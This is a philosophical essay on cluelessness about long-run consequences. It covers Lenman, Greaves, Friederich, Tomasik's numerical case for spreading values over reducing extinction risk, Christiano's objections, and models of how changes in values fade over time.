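# Cluelessness about the long-run effects of trying to change values

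## Value interventions and the two kinds of cluelessness

Some people try to improve the distant future by changing what others value. For example, a donor might fund a campaign to make the public care more about animals, hoping that the new attitude will last and protect animals for centuries. Whether the campaign does more good than harm then depends mostly on events that nobody now alive will see. Moral philosophers say that someone is *clueless* about a choice when that person can't tell which option will have better consequences overall.

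The campaign is a *value intervention*, a deliberate attempt to influence the future by changing the values that people, institutions or AI systems hold. A charity that writes school lessons about the interests of future generations, hoping that pupils will pass the concern on, is attempting another. A group might also lobby for a constitutional clause that obliges courts to consider people who will live in two hundred years. A company that trains an AI system has to give it some values, and its staff may choose them partly because they expect such systems to make many of the world's decisions.

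People usually compare acts with uncertain results by their *expected value*, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of making the future 10 units better and a 40% chance of making it 20 units worse. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. The *sign* of an act is whether its expected value, compared with not acting, is positive or negative. This campaign's sign is negative, even though it is more likely to do good than harm.

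*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are of particular moral importance in judging what to do now. Some longtermists go further and hold that such effects mainly determine what people ought to do. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, examines this stronger version. An *impartial altruist* judges acts by all their consequences for everyone, however distant in time or space. Few people always reason this way, but a donor who funds the campaign for its effects in the year 2400 does so for at least that donation, and cluelessness is a problem for this kind of reasoning in particular. In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any act to any other, largely because of consequences that nobody has thought of, but adds that rules against dishonesty and virtues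 like compassion can still guide people.

### Lenman's argument

Much of the current debate responds to the philosopher James Lenman's article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Lenman imagines a bandit called Richard who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so Hitler's millions of victims are in a sense Richard's victims too.

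This case isn't unusual. Derek Shiller points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that the number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back. By Angie's time Hitler's tree has something like 2<sup>100</sup> places, far more than the number of people alive, so the same people must fill many of them. Most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century had Hitler among them. Anyone who spared, fed or married one of those people helped bring about Hitler's birth, as Richard did.

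MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout from an ethics course, sets out the general argument. Acts that change who will exist typically have massive effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts, such as killings, are plainly of this kind, and a great many trivial acts help to bring such acts about. The consequences people can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, as consequentialism holds, then people can almost never tell whether they are acting rightly. Nobody could even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since that too changed who later came to exist. But everybody can tell that he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

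Lenman wanted to refute consequentialism, and consequentialists have ways to defend it. The donor has a problem whoever is right. Hilary Greaves observes in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and a theory can't give weight to something nobody has any idea about. Someone who funds a campaign purely for its consequences is more exposed to this problem than most people.

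Greaves argues that even an ordinary act can have massive effects, against the suggestion by G. E. Moore in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart in 1973 that an act's effects dwindle over time, like ripples on a pond. In her example, she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at slightly different times, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. A different child grows up, acts differently and changes who meets whom, so the number of people whose existence depends on the old lady's crossing grows with each generation.

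Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that these good and bad effects are also unlikely to balance out. Suppose each unforeseen effect makes the world better or worse by one unit, with equal chances and independently of the rest. After n effects the average total is zero, but the average *size* of the total, ignoring its sign, grows in proportion to the square root of n. It is about 8 units after 100 effects, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, the unforeseen effects will almost certainly swamp it. Greaves concludes that nobody can ever be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

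Shiller has a better version of the ripples idea. If the world contains enough genuine chance, any act leaves open an enormous set of possible futures. The sets left open by two different acts will look alike, as two very large random samples from the same population do. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck makes no difference to which card someone draws after a fair shuffle. The generations between Richard and Hitler may have shuffled history in the same way. Richard's mercy made Hitler himself possible, but it may hardly have changed the chance that somebody like Hitler would come along.

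Shiller's argument requires that the futures a routine act leaves open resemble a random sample of all the futures that were open before it. This is plausible for crossing a road, but much less plausible for a campaign meant to raise the share of futures in which people treat animals well.

Alan Hájek's *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024) makes the more radical complaint that there is often no fact about what an act that nobody performed would have led to. If the passer-by had gone to the pub instead, some couple might have conceived this child or that one. Each child had some chance of being conceived, but there is no truth about which one would have been. If Hájek is right, the question of which act has the better actual consequences often has no answer, and people who care about consequences should work with probabilities.

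### How unknown effects can cancel

Greaves also appeals to probabilities. She grants nearly all of Lenman's claims about actual consequences but denies that they matter for deciding what to do, because a sensible person chooses by expected value.

Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, where walking past would not. It is exactly as plausible that walking past would lead to the dictator and helping would not. If each story has probability p, and v is the value of having the dictator rather than not (a large negative number), then together the two stories add p × v − p × v = 0 to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. The same goes for every other story of this type, so only the foreseeable effects remain, and they favour helping.

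This is *simple cluelessness*, which is ignorance of long-run effects where the evidence is symmetrical between the options. Helping the old lady across may be barely more than 50% likely to turn out better, yet still have a clearly higher expected value, because her safe crossing has the same value however the rest of history goes. The MIT handout has a good reply to Lenman, which is that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, also holds that high stakes we can't see don't overturn ordinary verdicts about expected value.

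Giving both stories the same probability relies on a *principle of indifference*. Roughly, someone with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give the two equal probability. Lenman and many philosophers of science reject the principle because its general form leads to contradictions. Suppose all someone knows about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The cover is either red or not red, so by the principle the probability of red should be one half. But the cover is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, so the probability of red should be one fifth. Nothing in the person's evidence makes one way of dividing up the possibilities the correct one.

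Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but replies that some restricted version must be true. A person who knows only that someone is about to toss a coin should surely give heads a probability of one half. Medical statisticians commonly apply the principle when they interpret trials, by starting from a "flat" prior, an initial assignment of probabilities that favours no hypothesis. Nobody has stated precisely which restrictions are right, but Greaves thinks the principle plainly applies to the case of the old lady, because each story about helping her has a precise counterpart about not helping. Elinor Mason is less hopeful in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), arguing that the principle has no independent defence but that practical rationality can't do without it, so anyone who gives it up loses far more than consequentialism.

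Someone who was 90% sure that helping old ladies produces dictators, and admitted to having no reason for thinking so, would seem to be making a mistake, whether or not philosophers can state the exact rule against it.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves then turns to a kind of case in which no version of the principle helps. *Complex cluelessness* is ignorance of long-run effects where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves defines it by three conditions on a pair of acts, A1 and A2:

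- **CC1.** There are some reasons to think that A1's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than A2's.
- **CC2.** There are some reasons to think that A2's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than A1's.
- **CC3.** It is unclear how to weigh up these reasons against one another.

Greaves calls effects "unforeseeable" when people can't predict them with reasonable confidence and have no clear overall reason to think one act likelier than the other to cause them. People can still have reasons about such effects, because they can have hints of what an act might lead to. The word "systematically" excludes cases like the dictator's, where an act merely happens to be a link in a long chain of accidents.

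Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Independent evaluators have ranked it among the most cost-effective charities, mainly by estimating how many deaths of children under five the nets prevent. In lecture slides on the same topic, she uses a round figure of $3,000 per life saved. If the child lives another 60 years in good health, the cost is about $50 per year of healthy life, which is very cheap.

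The calculation leaves out the later effects of saving the child. The saved child adds one person to the population and will probably have children later. But parents may have fewer children once they expect the ones they have to survive, so even the direction of the effect on population is open to dispute. If population does go up, that might mean more ideas and more lives worth living, or more pressure on an overcrowded planet. Greaves doesn't believe the harm from overpopulation outweighs the child's life, but she thinks nobody can entirely rule it out.

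Health aid may also have knock-on effects that don't involve population. The political scientist Emily Clough has argued that when outsiders pay for clinics, governments in poor countries may feel less need to provide good health care, and citizens may stop demanding it. Greaves adds in her slides that saving lives may change how wealthy a society becomes, which may in turn change the risk of human extinction. She thinks the total of such effects is almost certainly larger than the 60 years of life that the evaluators counted, but she can't say whether it is good or bad, even in expectation.

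Symmetry justifies giving the good and bad possibilities equal probability in the dictator case, but it is missing here. The possibility that moving my hand sets off a hurricane is exactly matched by the possibility that keeping it still does. But the case that the world has too many people draws on facts about food, land and climate, while the case that it has too few draws on quite different facts. Greaves says no plausible rule requires people to give a claim and its denial equal probability whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

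The donor could still pick some probabilities and calculate the expected value. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen calls the view that this solves the problem "the Naïve Response", arguing that the evidence often doesn't support any precise probabilities. Greaves, however, allows that the view may in the end be correct, though she goes on to explore imprecise credences (beliefs better represented by a range of probabilities than by a single number).

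She also raises a doubt about her own account. Decisions about going to war, choosing a degree, having children or even giving up caffeine seem to meet the three conditions, yet most people make them without feeling clueless. Either donors should relax in the same way, or the three conditions don't fully explain why the charity case is so troubling. DiGiovanni's partial answer is that in everyday life people usually understand well how their choices bring about results on the scale they care about, and they have a record of success in similar situations. Someone giving up caffeine can also ask a friend who tried it. An impartial altruist who wants to compare effects over all of future history has neither that understanding nor such a record.

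### Which acts does the problem affect?

Elaine Lok-Lam Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the line between simple and complex cases doesn't hold, because simple cases become complex when examined closely enough. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger. They may then grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Some of them may give to malaria charities, with the uncertain effects on population that Greaves described. Walking past the old lady is less likely to inspire generosity in her grandchildren, so it has no matching chain of effects.

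Yim is probably right that few acts, if any, are purely simple cases, but that doesn't mean the distinction fails. Greaves's conditions require reasons to expect *substantially* better consequences, and the link between helping one old lady cross the road and a changed population is so weak that a person could reasonably deny there is any such reason. Some acts may have mixed effects, most of which cancel while a few don't. In any case, the objection doesn't help people who fund value interventions. If Yim is right, they still face complex cluelessness about their campaigns, and so does anyone deciding whether to help the old lady.

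Simon Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025) offers a more useful way to distinguish the two kinds of cluelessness. Friederich first loosens the test for simple cluelessness, because exact symmetry is too much to ask even in the old lady's case. Helping her makes it more likely that the helper will be friends with her five years later, or in love with her son. Friederich says it is enough that there is no reason to think either act's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better.

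Friederich then borrows a distinction from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. A causal link is *insensitive* if it would still hold under many changes in the surrounding circumstances. Flicking a switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather. A link is *sensitive* if small changes would break it. Suppose that helping the old lady leads, through a series of traffic delays, to the conception of a boy called Max. His conception also depended on countless other details, so it is arbitrary to single out the helper as its cause. Friederich claims that simple cluelessness usually concerns sensitive links, while complex cluelessness usually concerns several fairly insensitive links that work in opposite directions. He admits exceptions. A traveller at an unmarked fork in the road has no clue which way leads to the harbour. This is simple cluelessness, even though her choice of road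 quite reliably determines whether she catches her boat.

Friederich uses this to defend the malaria donor. The fear that saving lives leads to ecological collapse rests on a claim about how the world generally works, and decades of evidence bear on it. Life expectancy has risen, child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen, and the predicted catastrophes haven't happened. Local side effects can also be studied. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked at whether the nets breed resistance in mosquitoes, distort the market for nets, cause unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and judged that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. A net might also save a future warlord, but that depends on a long run of coincidences, so Friederich sets this fear aside as simple cluelessness.

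This defence is good, but it doesn't address all of Greaves's worry. GiveWell's checks concern harms that would show up within years. A good record since the 1960s is evidence against the gloomiest forecasts about population, but we can't infer from it what a larger population will mean for the next thousand years. Friederich does establish that the near-term donor has something to check.

Friederich is much less hopeful about deliberate attempts to shape the distant future. By his account, Greaves has recommended such attempts as a response to complex cluelessness, reasoning that if long-run effects dominate anyway, we should aim at them directly, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction or permanent dystopia. Friederich replies that this can make the problem worse. To influence the far future, people have to find causal links that hold under a wide range of conditions, but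 where there is one such link there are usually others. Research on reflecting sunlight away from the earth could cool the planet, but it could also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Cuts in nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting. A company that races to the front of AI development to steer it well could shorten the time available for making AI safe. Friederich says that attempts to shape which values govern civilisation in the very long run could backfire in the same way. He doesn't dismiss all such efforts as hopeless, but he says that exceptions are surprisingly hard to find.

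### The campaign for animals

CC1 and CC2 both hold when we compare funding the donor's campaign with leaving the money in the bank. We have definite reasons to expect good long-run effects from the campaign. People who care about animals are more likely to vote for laws that protect them and to teach their children the same concern, and a law can outlive the people who passed it. We also have definite reasons to expect bad long-run effects, such as the chance that a backlash leaves people caring less than before.

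Neither set of reasons cancels out by symmetry. The mirror image of the hopeful story would be that *not* running the campaign makes people care more about animals and then pass better laws, and nobody would think this equally likely. The story about backlash has no mirror image either, since people don't react angrily to advertisements that never appeared. Appealing to indifference therefore won't let the donor cancel the possible harms or a critic cancel the possible benefits.

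Friederich's distinction makes the donor's position even more awkward. If the campaign's effects in three hundred years depend on countless accidents, like the conception of Max, they cancel in expectation and the campaign has little or no long-run value. If the campaign instead changes attitudes in a dependable way that survives historical accidents, its long-run effects do count, but so does every equally dependable way in which a change in attitudes could do harm. The predictability the donor needs for the campaign to work also allows it to backfire systematically. A developer who chooses an AI system's values for the sake of the far future is in the same position.

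The malaria donor is better off in one respect, because a child has still been saved even if nobody can say anything about the effects of bednets after the first few decades. The campaign may have near-term results too, perhaps better conditions for some hens, but its donor paid for the doubtful long-run effects, which are only side effects in the malaria charity's case. The campaign's donor also can't go and look, as GiveWell did, because a trial would have to run for three centuries.

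To resist this argument, a defender of the campaign should probably challenge CC3. Having reasons on both sides doesn't by itself make anyone clueless. There are reasons against wearing a seat belt, for example, and everybody knows how to weigh them. Perhaps the case for spreading concern for animals is similar, because although backlash is possible, a society that cares about animals is so much more likely to treat them well that the balance is obvious. To show this, the defender has to say how likely the campaign is to change the values of the far future, in which direction, and how much that change would matter.

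## The numerical case for spreading values, and the first objections

Brian Tomasik attempted a defence of this kind in a 2013 essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He compared spreading a value with the other main way of trying to improve the far future, reducing the risk of human extinction. He concluded that people with rare values usually do much more good, by their own standards, by spreading those values than by reducing that risk. He has since retracted part of the essay, but his model is simple enough that we can see which assumptions produce its result.

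### Tomasik's model

Tomasik's example is Bob, who wants to fill the universe with *utilitronium*, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people think this would be boring and worthless. Tomasik has mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because he thinks space colonisation could create astronomical amounts of suffering. But he says the argument works for any rare goal, including a universe full of cheesecake.

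Suppose N people are competing to shape the future and U of them want utilitronium. Let P be the chance that humans colonise space. If every competitor has an equal chance of getting their way, or if they split the universe equally, Bob can expect a fraction U/N of a colonised universe to become utilitronium. He gives a value of 1 to a universe full of utilitronium, 0 to an empty one, and roughly 0 to one full of whatever most people would build instead, since utilitronium would produce happiness so much more efficiently. So for Bob, the expected value of the future is P × U/N.

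Bob can increase either part of this product. If he works against extinction and raises P by X%, he adds X% × P × U/N. If he wins people over and raises U by Y%, he adds Y% × P × U/N. The two expressions differ only in X and Y, so Bob should pick whichever percentage he can make larger. (Tomasik calls X the percentage cut in extinction risk, but he multiplies it by P, so strictly it is a percentage rise in the chance of colonisation. The difference matters little unless P is close to 0 or 1.)

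Tomasik guesses that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1%, while a similar organisation promoting utilitronium might achieve a Y of 1%, 5% or 10%. A large Y is easy to achieve when there are few supporters, because k new supporters increase the existing number, U, by a fraction k/U. Recruiting 50,000 people is a 1% increase if 5 million already want utilitronium, but only a 0.1% increase, the same as the extinction group's X, if 50 million do.

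But if we replace Y% with k/U, U cancels out and Bob's gain from persuasion becomes P × k/N. A recruit is therefore worth as much to Bob when his cause is popular as when it is rare. Survival, however, is worth little to him when hardly anyone shares his goal, because other people will fill the future with things he doesn't care about. That is largely why the model favours persuasion for rare values.

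### When other futures have some value

Tomasik sees this and relaxes the assumption. Let E be the value to Bob of a colonised universe without utilitronium, somewhere between 0 and 1. Preventing extinction now saves those futures too, so it is worth about X% × P × (U/N + E). Persuasion is still worth about Y% × P × U/N. Dividing the first by the second gives

(X/Y) × [1 + E ÷ (U/N)].

In Tomasik's example, 5,000 people out of 500 million want utilitronium, so U/N is 10<sup>−5</sup>, and E is 10<sup>−4</sup>. The bracket comes to 1 + 10, and the ratio is 11X/Y, so extinction work is better only if X is more than one eleventh of Y. If X is 0.1%, Bob needs a Y of 1.1% to break even, which is 55 new supporters. Tomasik thinks X/Y could easily be 1/1000 or lower, and at 1/1000 persuasion is about 90 times as good as extinction work.

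This shows that a rare value can still be worth spreading even when nearly all the value of survival lies in other people's futures, but not that this holds for every plausible E. Suppose Bob thinks an ordinary good future, with healthy people doing things they enjoy, is a tenth as valuable as utilitronium. The bracket then rises to about 10,000, so even with X/Y at 1/1000, preventing extinction is about ten times as good as persuasion.

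The donor who funds a campaign for animals is probably closer to this second case. Concern for animals is already fairly common, and someone who cares about them may well think a future full of flourishing humans is worth a lot.

*Better Futures*, a set of essays from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar, more recent comparison. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 1% of the value it could, failing to flourish loses 0.99 × 0.99 of the possible value and failing to survive loses 0.01 × 0.01, so the first problem is almost 10,000 times as large as the second. This compares the sizes of the two problems, but a donor also needs to know how much of either one a donation would solve.

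### What Bob has to assume

Bob's calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. His campaign increases the number of people who want utilitronium.
2. Utilitronium really is as valuable as he thinks.
3. Extra supporters today mean extra supporters when people settle what to do with the universe.
4. The campaign changes nothing else, such as the chance of survival or the quality of the futures that other people build.

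Tomasik acknowledges the third in a footnote, where he says that U/N is really the share of supporters in the far future, which may rise without a campaign or fall back after one has raised it. He still finds it plausible that a campaign could change that share by at least a single-digit percentage in expectation.

Tobias Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, adds that spreading better values helps only if people who hold them also act better. He thinks they usually will, but notes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, where a great many animals suffer.

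Under these assumptions, the value of Bob's campaign can't be negative, because it is the product of P, U/N and Y, which are all positive. The model therefore helps someone who already believes there is a benefit to estimate its size. A small side effect would be enough to cancel that benefit. In Tomasik's example, 500 new supporters raise U/N by one part in a million. If the campaign also irritates enough people to make the futures that everyone else builds 1% worse, E falls from 0.0001 to 0.000099. This loss is also one part in a million, and it applies to nearly the whole universe, so Bob gains nothing. If E fell by 2%, the campaign would be harmful.

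### Fighting over shares

In *Against moral advocacy*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) finds it far-fetched that anyone could change a society's values for the long term, but he mainly objects that such a change wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

A post called *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes several of Christiano's reasons. People with different values can each use their resources to enlarge the pie or to enlarge their own slice, and all would much prefer that everyone enlarge the pie. The choice is therefore a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, but all do worse if everyone betrays than if everyone cooperates. Christiano says he would often cooperate even without any realistic hope that the other side will reciprocate. He reaches this view partly by imagining someone facing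 the dilemma with a perfect copy of himself, then asking how different the copy would have to become before betrayal made sense.

He has a practical reason too. Altruists depend on broad support from the rest of the world, and it's easier to get permission, money and help for a project that most people think is good. He also gives some weight to what other people would want after careful reflection, even where he would still disagree with them.

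Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) gives a numerical example of how fighting can leave both sides worse off than compromising. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to remove the suffering even if most habitats disappear. If they fight, each side has a 50% chance of gaining complete control of the future. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of fighting is 50. But the ecologists may care most about species diversity and large animals, so the welfarists could leave those mostly alone and concentrate on the insects. If both sides think this deal is 60% as good as total victory, each gets 60 for certain.

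For an impartial altruist who gives both sides' values equal weight, the total in this example is 100 whoever wins the fight. A campaign that raises one side's odds from 50% to 60% therefore adds nothing and wastes money. If it also ruins the chance of a deal, it destroys 20 units, because the deal was worth 120 in total. So this objection casts doubt on whether spreading values does more good than harm, at least for someone who thinks other people's values count. Bob, who gives them no weight, would see only his own odds improving, unless he expected his rivals to respond with campaigns of their own.

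In his original essay, Tomasik replied to the charge that everyone would neglect extinction if they all reasoned like Bob. He said that most people will go on trying to prevent extinction because they care about their grandchildren and don't want to die. He added that even if nine friends with other causes copied Bob, the loss to extinction work would be only ten times Bob's own contribution, and persuasion might be 10 or 100 times as effective as that work. His estimate of how many people Bob influences is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection that Bob and his rivals would be spending money to cancel each other out. Tomasik's paper on compromise quotes a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should each send some of their funds to a cause they both support.

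In a note at the top of the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik says he now disagrees with it "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas", and credits Christiano with changing his mind after some initial resistance. He makes an exception for using logical arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, which he thinks others should welcome.

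Tomasik explains the exception in his paper on compromise. An activist who uses evidence and good arguments to persuade people that the death penalty is wrong leaves them better informed, which most of them want to be. One who uses deceptive images and ominous music only moves support from one side to the other. Tomasik admits that the distinction depends on the listener. He imagines a farmer who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind by any method, so even a sound argument technically harms him.

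If Bob relies on this exception and only lays out arguments fairly, he can't be sure what his listeners will conclude, and some who mildly favoured utilitronium may decide against it. He can still say this does them a service, but he can no longer assume that Y is positive.

Baumann thinks the zero-sum objection is much weaker against the campaigns that altruists usually run. Altruistic values are hardly ever exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare, and many people who disagree with effective altruists lose little or nothing when there are more effective altruists. He also warns against counting the same problem twice, as both competition and backlash.

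A further reply, on behalf of animals, starts from Tomasik's claim that a compromise between factions inevitably reflects how much power each one has. Chickens have none and can't negotiate, so a deal among the existing factions will protect them only as far as some humans already care about them. Making more people care can bring a neglected party into the bargain. It still takes something from people who want cheap meat, and some of them would fight it.

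Compromise also requires the other parties to keep to it. A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* objects that in practice the winners are often people who praise growing the pie while arranging to take it all. The post acknowledges that altruists may need to spend some resources on defending their share.

### Being wrong about the value

Bob may be mistaken about utilitronium. Even someone who has thought about ethics more carefully than 99.9% of humanity has about eight million peers, many of whom will disagree with any given view. *Considerations for growing the pie* similarly advises readers to think of empowering themselves and their friends as empowering well-meaning people who may be wrong about important things.

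How much this matters depends on what happens if the value turns out to be wrong. Suppose Bob is 80% confident that the value is right. If a mistaken campaign would be useless, he should cut his estimate of its benefits by a fifth, which leaves the estimate positive. If a mistaken campaign would do harm, the estimate becomes negative once that harm is more than four times the hoped-for benefit, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Utilitronium is a risky value by this test, because its supporters want to use matter that could otherwise have gone to friendship, art and everything else that people care about. Concern for animals looks safer, because if it turned out that hens can't suffer, people would only have wasted money on better barns.

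Perhaps people will find the right values without Bob's help as they become wiser, which would make his campaign unnecessary but not harmful. Tomasik replies that survival forces living things to become more intelligent, because they all have to cope with the same world, but nothing similar pushes them towards the values he cares about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also questions whether current agreement shows that people's values are converging. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree about them and still want very different things in the end.

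Doubts about values may also be a reason to work on preventing extinction instead. People with very different moral views agree that extinction would be terrible, and a surviving civilisation has more time to work out which values are right. The case for preventing extinction therefore depends less on already having the right values. I think this is a good argument for most people, but Tomasik fears that a surviving civilisation would spread suffering through space, and for someone with that fear, preventing extinction may do more harm than good. In any case, the argument doesn't change how valuable Bob's campaign is, only how valuable it must be to be the better choice.

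### How much of the change would last?

Bob has almost no evidence for his Y. A charity that hands out leaflets about factory farms will find it difficult to count how many readers then eat less meat, and harder to find out whether they did so because they now care more about animals. Nobody has measured whether readers pass that concern on in a form that will help animals centuries later. Figures such as 1% or 10% are guesses, and so is the 0.1% for extinction work, so the lack of evidence doesn't favour either side of Tomasik's comparison. It should probably make the donor expect a smaller effect. It would cast doubt on whether the effect is positive only if there were also some reason to think that leaflets put people off.

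Christiano thought that convincing a further 10% of the world to share his values would add less than 1% to the value of the future through the effect on far-future values. On Tomasik's simple headcount, an extra tenth of the competitors could be worth up to a tenth of everything a colonised universe might offer. Christiano's estimate therefore implies a discount of at least a factor of ten. Applying that discount to the example with 5,000 supporters reduces persuasion's advantage from ninetyfold to ninefold at most. Persuasion would still be the better option there, but it would be the worse one wherever its original advantage was less than tenfold.

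Baumann replies that spreading values could have benefits that don't depend on the values of the far future. New supporters can act within their own lifetimes, for example by helping to decide how people build advanced AI, and this could matter even if the general mix of values later reverted. He also thinks that convincing a small minority may achieve much of the good, because the easiest ways of reducing suffering come first. For example, societies with fairly little concern for farm animals still require slaughterhouses to stun them. If he is right, the first few supporters do more good than Tomasik's proportional formula implies.

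A discount like Christiano's shrinks benefits and harms by the same factor, so it can't turn a benefit into a harm. Whether a factor of ten is close to right depends on how long changes in values last.

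## Whether changes in values fade with time

Suppose the donor's campaign for animals improves the lives of some hens over the next ten years, a benefit worth 5 units, and also changes public attitudes in a way that may matter for thousands of years. If the new attitudes soon disappear, their expected effect on the distant future is close to zero. The campaign is then worth about 5 units, and the donor can judge it by its effect on the hens. This fading of an act's expected effects towards zero as the time horizon lengthens is called *washing out*.

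Under complex cluelessness, the long-run effect may be worth 1,000 units or −1,000, and the donor has no good way to tell which is closer to the truth. Adding 5 units for the hens therefore doesn't show whether the campaign does more good than harm. Someone who thinks long-run effects wash out can choose by near-term effects, as most people do anyway, but someone who is clueless about long-run effects needs a further argument for leaving them out. The donor would be disappointed if the effects washed out, but would find it much easier to judge whether the campaign was good or bad overall.

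### A simple model of decay

If there is a 1% chance each year that something undoes the change in attitudes a campaign produced, the chance that the change survives for t years is 0.99<sup>t</sup>, which is 37% after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years. The expected duration of the change is the sum of these chances, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/0.01 = 100 years. In a future lasting a million years, the campaign achieves, in expectation, one ten-thousandth of what a permanent change would.

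The difference also ends once society would have adopted the new attitudes without the campaign. If that also has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected duration falls to about 50 years.

Christiano's discount shrinks benefits and harms equally, but in practice they may fade at different rates. Suppose a campaign creates new sympathy for animals that does 3 units of good a year and fades at 2% a year, and a backlash that does 2 units of harm a year and fades at 1%. At first the campaign does more good than harm. But because the backlash fades more slowly, it does 2/0.01 = 200 units of harm in total, while the sympathy does only 3/0.02 = 150 units of good.

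Nobody knows the true rate at which changes in values fade, and even a small chance that it is very low can greatly increase a change's expected duration. Someone might be 99% sure that the rate is 1% a year but allow a 1% chance that it is one in a million a year. Over a million years, the expected duration is then about 6,400 years instead of 100, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of the lower rate.

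Unpredictability alone doesn't make expected effects fade. In a note to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Christian Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values get better or worse by one step at random in each period. A campaign that moves it from +2 to +3 leaves its expected position one step higher at every later date than it would otherwise have been. Nobody could distinguish the campaign's contribution from the other changes, but it never shrinks. For the effect to fade, something has to pull society's values back, or society has to be heading for the same values with or without the campaign.

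### Tarsney's model

Tarsney mainly asks whether the enormous size of the future can make up for fading. He imagines a donor choosing how to spend $1 million. Spent on public health programmes in poor countries, the money would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on research into preventing extinction, it would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years, which is when Tarsney's "far future" begins. He uses extinction because it is easy to quantify, but he means the model to cover attempts to improve moral values too.

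After that date, *nullifying events* can wipe out the difference the donor made. A war might destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. Once either kind of event has happened, it no longer matters whether the donor succeeded. If such events occur at a rate of r per year, the chance of none by time t is e<sup>−rt</sup>, and the expected value of the research is

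p × ∫ V(t) × e<sup>−rt</sup> dt.

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, and V(t) is how much better a year at time t is with a civilisation than without one.

Tarsney mostly chooses numbers unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if humanity spent all its labour for a thousand years on survival, it could raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He considers two kinds of future. In the *steady state* model, people stay on Earth and V(t) remains at 6 billion years of healthy life per year. In the *cubic growth* model, they spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star, so the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time.

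The table gives the value of extinction research as a multiple of the value of the public health programmes.

| Nullifying events per year | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

With space settlement, the research is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about one event every 7,400 years. Without settlement, r has to be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. The second threshold is easy to check because the integral is roughly V/r when V is constant. The research then yields 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> × 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ r years of healthy life, which equals 10,000 when r is 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.

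These thresholds depend heavily on the other guesses. If spending $1 million reduced risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as today, then r would only have to be below 0.006, even if nobody left the solar system.

Tarsney also thinks it is a mistake to rely on a single best guess. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or less. The research would then be about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because nearly all the value comes from very unlikely outcomes, and he leaves open whether such small probabilities should govern people's choices.

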